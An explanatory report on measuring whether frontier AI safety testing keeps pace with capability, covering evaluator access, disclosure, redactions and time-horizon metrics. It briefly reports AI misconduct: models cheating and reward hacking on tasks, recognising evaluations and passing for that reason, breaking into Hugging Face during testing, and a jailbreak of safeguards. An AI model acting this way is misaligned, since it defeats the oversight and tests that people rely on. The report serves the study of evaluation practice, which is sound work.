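# Measuring Whether the Testing of Frontier AI Models Keeps Pace With Their Capability

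## What keeping pace means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are examples from 2026. Developers usually release such a model with a system card, a document that describes their tests, their safeguards and the remaining risks. Much of the testing is for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to attack computer systems, or to do AI research without people. Some developers also check whether a model can deceive its supervisors.

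These tests differ greatly in the time and resources they require. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds. The least demanding is a benchmark comparison, in which the developer runs the new model on standard sets of questions or tasks. If it scores consistently below an older model that was safe enough to release, the developer can usually conclude that the new one is too. A bottleneck assessment identifies what an amateur currently lacks to carry out an attack, such as laboratory skill, and tests whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates. Benchmark comparisons take days, bottleneck assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and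 simulations require so many resources that the Forum doubts whether developers can run one for every model.

Developers run their own tests, and external evaluators add to them. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or practices. Examples are Apollo Research; METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own; and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from about a year after it began work, argues that outsiders can check companies' claims and have no conflict of interest when choosing which risks to examine, and that a state body can draw on knowledge of national security. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes outside teams that run their own tests on an early checkpoint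 (a version of the model saved during training), assessors who review OpenAI's methods, and specialists who try the model on problems from their own field and report back.

### Effort, coverage, evidence and adequacy

The question "Is testing keeping pace?" combines four things. Effort is the time, people and computing power that go into testing. Coverage is the range of risks and situations that the tests reach. Evidence is what the results show about the model. Adequacy is whether the evidence supports the decision at hand, such as continuing to train the model, letting staff use it, or releasing it.

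The testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, illustrates the difference between effort, coverage and findings. The effort included a three-week evaluation by METR, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published access times. For coverage, OpenAI arranged for outside testers to assess long autonomous work, scheming, subversion of oversight, laboratory planning and hacking. Among the findings, METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, partly because of an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning. The same review turned up many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Whether all this justified releasing GPT-5 is a separate question that can't be settled by counting days of testing.

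The four do not always go together. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026 and put in some effort but, as miclchen notes, gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Coverage can also be thinner than it looks. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a weak result in one area is little evidence of how the model would perform in the others.

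The gap between having evidence and having adequate evidence is the easiest to miss. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey on the use of its model, but METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall level of risk, given its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

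A small effort can also be adequate. If a model scores well below the frontier on broad benchmarks, a few days of automated comparison may be enough for the decision.

Testing done in time for the release decision can still come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that managing AI risk should not centre on testing before public release, because such testing suits products whose main danger is to the customer. A model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it during training or if it takes unexpected actions inside the company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Even the best pre-release report would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

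The field also has no agreed standard of adequacy. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra sees an urgent need for much more concrete evidence, which evaluators should publish as fully as they can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. Such a scale would at least show readers how much confidence an audit is meant to give.

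All this limits what any measure of pace can show. Effort can be counted, and so can some of coverage, but people care about adequacy, which always takes judgement. If days of testing rose exactly in step with capability, that would be mildly reassuring, but it would leave largely open whether the testing was adequate.

### Why effort might have to grow

More capable models require more testing. If a model cannot help with a biological weapon, testers can stop once they have shown that. Once a model can help, the developer has to add safeguards, test whether they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a sequence that the Frontier Model Forum sets out in its account of developers' safety frameworks. Crossing a threshold therefore adds a second round of testing. New abilities can also require new tests. For example, a new way of taking in information that made a model useful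 at the laboratory bench could call for thorough testing even if the model's general scores were unremarkable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that more powerful models have needed stronger safeguards and harder risk assessments.

As models improve, tests need longer tasks, which take more expert time to build. Evaluators often describe a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, in terms of the time a human expert would need. Measuring this requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. People have to write those tasks and then complete them, or at least estimate how long they would take. Timing an expert on a two-week task takes two weeks, before any model has tried it. METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time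 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account of the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure as they rise.

Sometimes the materials for a test are also expensive. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

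Keeping pace also depends on the stakes. If a missed danger would do twice the harm, a tester must halve the chance of missing it to keep the expected loss the same. The extra work this requires varies widely depending on how the tests combine.

Suppose each test has a one-in-five chance of catching a particular danger, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all miss it is 0.8ⁿ. Three more tests roughly halve that chance (0.8³ is about 0.51), whether the suite already has ten tests or a hundred, so the effort needed grows much more slowly than the stakes. The effort grows faster for rare failures. If a model runs n times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Halving that upper bound takes twice as many runs, so doubling the stakes doubles the work.

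Both sums assume that each run gives the tester new information. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can break that assumption. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them can pass a whole suite for that reason alone, and running the suite again adds nothing. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that frontier models can already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some of them reason about how to respond. The tester then needs a different kind of test, or a closer look at the model, rather than more of the same tests.

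### Why it might not

Most of the work on a test suite is done once. The AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its evaluations, and drafts the report, before a model arrives, so that the team can start at once. It also built Inspect, a free software framework that other organisations can use to run evaluations. Once a suite exists, testing another model takes computing power and some checking. Days and staff per model could therefore fall with no loss of scrutiny, and a measure based only on days would then be too pessimistic.

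Test suites become less useful as models improve. Many frontier models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, and a test that every model passes can't separate stronger models from weaker ones. Cisco, the networking company, built a new internal benchmark in July 2026 because existing ones could not measure its security models properly. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that uniform scores of 95% may mean that companies are training on the benchmark. Reusing a suite saves the most work when capability improves slowly, but people are worried about rapid improvement.

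Automation could have a larger effect on whether testing keeps pace, because testing tools might improve along with the models they test. The AI Security Institute already has language models grade answers and checks their grades against human experts' scores. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning was partly automated, and people could hardly have read that much text in three weeks. If one evaluator with good tools does what five did before, a count of person-days will miss the gain. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. So as of November 2026, automation helps a good deal with running and grading tests but much less with inventing the new ones that a worn-out suite needs. The AI Security Institute also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

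A third possibility is that most releases are small steps. The Frontier Model Forum holds that a model which improves only slightly on one already assessed often needs less intensive testing, while a large jump calls for earlier and more thorough work. The AI Security Institute built a similar idea into a pilot scheme with three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | When to use it | Time for the tests |
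|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, some expert probing | When light tests suggest a relevant gain over the previous best model | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes trials with human participants | After a significant jump or worrying standard results | Several weeks |

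This seems sensible, and it ties testing effort to the size of the step rather than the level of capability. It has two weak points. First, the light tests have to detect the jump, and the institute lists as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for those from a higher one. Second, small steps accumulate. After ten releases that each improve on the last by 10%, a model is about 2.6 times as capable as the one at the start, though no comparison between consecutive releases would have shown a large change. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full assessment would help, provided someone records which model that was.

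### Outside testing since 2023

The practice is recent. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. The team published an account of evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, and in the first half of that year it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. It became a separate organisation as METR in December 2023, a month after the British government's institute started work.

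METR did not have standing access to new models from the big companies, though many people in AI safety came to assume it did. In 2024 the public record suggested that METR had received no special access since Claude 2. It showed only one recent case of a company giving any of the main evaluators a model before release, when Google DeepMind shared one with the British institute on minimal terms. Companies were bringing in individual experts to probe their models, often for about ten hours each, but this differs from letting a specialist team run a test suite it has spent years building. Explanations for the limited access varied. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant engineering support, while people close to the evaluators thought the companies' willingness to share mattered more.

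As of late 2026, METR tests some leading models before release and has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic. But some testers told Axios in July that they now have days to test a model, down from weeks.

Those two developments point in opposite directions, and which matters more depends on how fast the models are changing. One way to measure how evaluation effort relates to capability is effort elasticity, the proportional change in effort divided by the proportional change in capability. The question is both how much effort changes when capability doubles and how much it should change.

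## What public documents disclose about testing

Calculating effort elasticity requires figures for effort, and most of these come from three kinds of public document. A system card accompanies a model's release. A risk report covers a developer's models as of a certain date, including models that only its staff use. Evaluators also publish accounts of what they tested, from short blog posts to long technical reports.

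Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and has separate sections on unreleased models and on the scope of its redactions. But length is a poor guide to completeness. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compared two documents from late 2025, Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's 150 pages on Claude Opus 4.5. Both described tests without giving the results.

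### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, so outside testing mattered more than usual. The card's opening safety overview lists "internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of the evidence, but it doesn't name the external testers or say when they did the work.

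OpenAI names the testers later in the card. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, worked with OpenAI on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack the model. OpenAI also lists sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and on the institute's tests of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. These sections are short. The institute's alignment work gets about two pages, and Apollo's section begins on the same page as the next chapter. That leaves little room to report dates, staffing, checkpoints and computing budgets alongside the findings.

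OpenAI also revised the Astra card after publication, on three dates in September. One revision corrected results on a health benchmark because the original test had been misconfigured. Readers who consult the card a few weeks apart can therefore record different numbers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. In its executive summary, the paragraph on AI research says that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That sentence does not name the tester or state the length of access or the method.

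METR's contribution to the same card is much more informative. For 10 business days, METR had API access, which let it send the model inputs and read the outputs, and it ran five tasks (METR, 2026). It was not paid. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR also wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, though someone who read only the executive summary could easily have assumed that it was.

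The list of testers may be incomplete too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the external evaluators as "including" METR and Frontier Design, so the absence of a third name is not evidence that there were only two.

### What evaluators add

Evaluators' own reports are often better sources for dates. SecureBio, which tests models for their usefulness in biological attacks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates each step: access on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, updated versions from OpenAI on 6 November, and a final report on 13 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days in total and one week with the updated versions. Its full technical report also reviews the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments.

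Evaluators can also state precisely what they received. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. For GPT-6.2 Astra, "railfree" meant a variant with no biological safeguards in the model or in the filters around it.

Headcount is harder to find, but some documents disclose it. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, or roughly 30 person-days. For METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports staffing equal to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, and free tokens from Anthropic (the units of text in which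 developers meter use of a model).

Such details are scattered, and even METR's list of updates is not a complete index of its own evaluations. The list includes the summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 but not those for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which METR also published on its website.

### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

Researchers have proposed standard forms to fix this. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, suggested in April 2025 that every evaluation report should state the context of the work as well as its results. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card. It has three general principles: justify the choices made, state the assumptions and admit the limitations. It also has six features:

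| Feature | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background |
| What | The system and purpose of the evaluation, whether the auditors will repeat it, and what would make the results obsolete |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores |
| Access and resources | How deeply the auditors could examine the system, with or without safeguards, and their time, computing power and funding |
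| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and who paid them |
| Review and communication | Independent review, ways to correct errors, definitions and a summary |

Access and resources matter most for measuring effort, but evaluators disclosed little about them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluation covered and 1.15 on how it worked, but only 0.35 on access and resources. Seven reports gave minimal information about access and resources, and the other 13 gave none.

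Integrity scored even lower, at 0.15. Only three reports got any credit for it, and all were by developers, two from Google and one from Cohere. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute scored zero on it. Practice has since improved, at least on this criterion. METR's 2026 summaries of the Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol evaluations both open with a note on independence.

These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks for review by stating that there was no independent review and justifying its absence. The scale is also coarse. A report that mentioned only API access would get a 1, the same as one that gave half the relevant dates. But the gap between 1.25 and 0.35 is too large to be explained by the coarseness of the scale.

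*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) is a far larger study, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 reported results from 30 organisations (the abstract gives 101,843 results). Software pulls records from existing databases, matches up different names for the same model or benchmark, and traces each score to the exact subset and scoring rule behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on a particular 500-question version of that test.

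The system then checks four things: whether a report includes the settings that someone would need to repeat the test, how much of the expected documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. On all four, reporting was poor:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting was missing.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation.
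- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Where developers and third parties both reported on the same thing, third parties filled in 16.6% of the fields for settings and developers filled in none.

Some of these gaps may come from the databases rather than the original reports. If a developer reported a setting in a PDF but nobody entered it into the database, the software would miss it. The study also covers only the documentation of benchmark scores, not how many days an evaluator had or how many people worked on the test. Still, if reporting is this thin for benchmark settings, which are easy to write down and rarely secret, there is little reason to expect better reporting of staffing and budgets.

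### A coding sheet

Evaluators do not yet use a common form, but readers can make their own. The sheet below has one row for each pair of evaluator and model, so a release with three outside testers gets three rows. If an evaluator received several versions of a model, each version needs its own line within the row.

| Field | What to enter | An entry from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and model | Names, plus the exact model | METR, Claude Opus 5.5 |
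| Sources | Every document used, with the date of the version read | GPT-6 Astra card, as revised on 29 September |
| Dates | Start and end of access, final findings, public release | SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra: access from 26 October, final report 13 November, release 17 November |
| People | Headcount and working days | METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring: two people, three weeks |
| Checkpoint | Version tested, safeguards on or off, relation to the released model | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol: final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
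| Access | Outputs only, or also raw reasoning, internals, documents and staff | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol: API, including raw reasoning |
| Computing budget | Tokens, money or hours of computing, and who paid | METR's November work at Anthropic: free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Terms | Payment, and who could edit, redact or veto the text | METR, Opus 5.5: unpaid, Anthropic could edit |
| Redactions | Whether there were any, and whether the conclusions relied on them | See the two METR reviews below |

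The most important rule is to distinguish undisclosed amounts from zeros. "Not disclosed" needs its own code, such as ND, which the reader should enter only after checking the system card, the announcement and the evaluator's own report. Zero means that a document reports the amount as zero. For example, METR's payment for the Opus 5.5 evaluation is zero because METR said the agreement was unpaid. If a system card gives no headcount, the entry is ND rather than zero, since somebody must have done the work.

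Two other codes are useful. R marks redacted information. D marks a figure the reader derived, such as the 30 person-days above, which assumes that both people worked full time, five days a week.

A small example shows how much the wrong code can distort the results. Suppose outsiders carry out ten evaluations a year, five with 10 working days of access and five with 2, so the true average is 6 days. In the first year, only the five 10-day access periods become public. In the second year, all ten access periods do, and nothing else changes.

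| Method | First year | Second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of published windows | 10 days | 6 days | Access fell by 40% |
| Missing windows counted as zero | 5 days | 6 days | Access rose by 20% |
| True average | 6 days | 6 days | No change |

Reporting a range is safer. If no window could plausibly have exceeded 15 days, the average for the first year lies between 5 and 12.5 days. The range is wide because the published figures leave so much uncertain. The share of evaluations with a published window should appear next to it.

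The example assumes that long access windows are made public more often, because a developer that gave an evaluator two days has less reason to advertise it. The bias could run the other way if evaluators mention their access mainly to complain about it. Disclosure habits also change over time. In June 2026, METR (2026) listed API access among the inputs to its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 but did not say how long the access lasted. By September, the equivalent passage on Mythos 5.1 gave the number of business days (METR, 2026). A chart of published windows would gain a point between those two releases whether or not METR's access had changed.

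### The tested version and the released one

A complete row can still describe a model that the public never used. When the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The six hours count as testing effort, but the finding applies to an earlier set of safeguards.

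SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much two versions of a model can differ. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With the external biological filters switched off, the first version refused 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which sent an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards also refused every request. The refusal rate entered in the sheet for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be 2.1% or 100%, depending on which version it came from.

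Testing an early version is reasonable. In this case it gave OpenAI time to fix the model before release, which testing only the final version would not have done. The sheet just has to distinguish between the versions.

Different names for the same model make this harder. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 November 2026 but contains observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks earlier. METR (2026) explains that its assessment of Anthropic, published a few days before the summary, calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". Without that explanation, a reader might well have recorded two different models.

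### Redactions

Developers usually have some control over what outsiders publish about them. METR's statements about its work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 describe this control unusually clearly, and two of them are useful to compare.

The first comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a light review based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

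The second comes from the November assessment, for which METR saw far more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

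A count of redactions means little without the access field next to it. The light review had no redactions partly because its reviewers had seen little secret material, while the November team had seen plenty that the developer could black out. Scoring documents by how few redactions they contain would wrongly rank the light review far above the November team's.

Even when a report has no redactions, readers may be unable to check the evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned the February report, drew on further non-public material from Anthropic and on non-public information from an earlier review.

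Redaction harms some measurements much more than others. The staffing, dates and number of interviews for the November assessment are public, so the effort can be recorded in the sheet almost completely. But the evidence was redacted, so readers have lost most of their ability to judge for themselves whether METR's conclusions follow.

Even a short redaction can change how a claim reads. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Both versions are compatible with the same estimate, but only readers of the private one would have known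 how close to 2 Anthropic thought the figure was.

A veto is worse than redaction for anyone filling in the sheet, because a vetoed review doesn't appear in it. Anthropic didn't veto the light review, but readers know that only because the review was published. They can't count the reviews that other developers may have stopped.

Silent omissions by the developer are just as hard to count. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of Anthropic after the August report because it volunteered a good deal of alarming information, but only on the condition that the company hadn't quietly left out the worst. An outsider who has read the full version can partly settle whether a developer has done so. METR read an unredacted copy for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which includes a synopsis of the redactions in the public copy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report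 (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no other redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals none of the developer's secrets, and it lets a reader replace an R in the sheet with a more useful note on whether the missing material would have mattered.

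## Measuring growth in capability

Calculating effort elasticity also requires a figure for growth in capability. Developers and evaluators publish many such figures, but the figures differ. In 2026, one measure showed Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier speed, while another showed OpenAI progressing at about seven times its earlier speed. Much of that gap probably comes from what each measure counts.

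### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper observed that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. The time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires and who average about five years of experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times,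 it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs altogether. Staff look for reward hacks, in which the model passes a task without doing the work, and correct the scores. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

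Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model makes 90 runs at each of four task lengths:

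| Human time | Successful runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 18 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of a task's length halves the model's odds of success. The odds therefore reach 1 to 1 at two hours, which is the model's 50% time horizon even though none of the tasks took two hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

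A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new hire's work, and somebody who already knew the code would be faster.

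### A faster trend and harder tasks

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. At the newer rate, the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year and 100-fold in two, compared with about 3.3-fold and 11-fold at the older rate.

Even people who work on these measurements have underestimated the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

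METR's test suite was running out of difficult tasks by then. Most of the tasks behind the original estimate took contractors eight hours or less, METR (2026) noted in February. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement in AI research. In one of these, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. They also failed METR's test of designing new evaluations.

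The new tasks show one reason capability is getting harder to measure. A computer can't easily check whether a research direction was a good choice, as it can check whether a program works, so people have to grade the answers, and they may disagree. This kind of judgement is also harder to improve through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. A horizon based on checkable tasks could therefore double several times while the model's judgement improved much less.

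### How uncertain the horizon is

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. That range represents 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or more than two years at seven months. The lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, but the comparison between the two models is more reliable than this suggests, because both attempted the same tasks and some of the errors would have affected both estimates.

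Saturation explains much of the intervals' width. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that took eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals, but 31 is still few. Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and that the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, as in the table above. A model that completed 60% of them would have an estimated horizon of 12 hours. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%, which corresponds to horizons of 6 to 27 hours.

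The upper end stretches furthest because each extra percentage point of success adds more hours than the last. Under the same assumptions, a model that completed 90% of the eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of 72 hours, and one that completed 95% would have a horizon of 152 hours. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long humans take on its longest tasks. In May 2026, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

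Modelling choices also add uncertainty, but they affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Systematic errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor and the growth rate does not change. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make the long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time as well.

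Whether each doubling of the horizon is an equal gain also matters when comparing capability with testing effort. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models now have horizons of many hours, so this unevenness distorts comparisons with old models more than comparisons between recent ones.

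### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. The curve resembles METR's, but difficulty is based on how well models do rather than how long people take. The index can also compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that took both tests.

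The index covers more subjects than METR's suite and can incorporate new benchmarks as old ones saturate. But its units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 143 isn't 10% more capable than one that scores 130, just as 22°C isn't 10% hotter than 20°C. Differences in points are meaningful within the index, but saying that capability has "doubled" requires another measure to define doubling.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI capability has a version of this problem. To say how fast AI is improving, researchers need a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement. Lewis thinks no such scale exists, because a benchmark score or a time horizon is related to capability but isn't the same thing. This objection matters little for rankings but more for claims about acceleration, because stretching the top of a scale can make steady progress look like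 acceleration.

A broad index can also hide uneven progress. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures, the three that showed it mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable speed-up. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

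### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

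In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods for improving AI systems harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. OpenAI published its own figures even though competitors can use them to see where it stands.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. This sevenfold acceleration, mentioned above, is based on less than a year of data after the break.

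Perplexity barely registered most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the two models, released almost three years apart, differ little on it. Nobody thinks they are about equally capable. OpenAI made most of the gains in that period after pretraining, especially with reasoning models.

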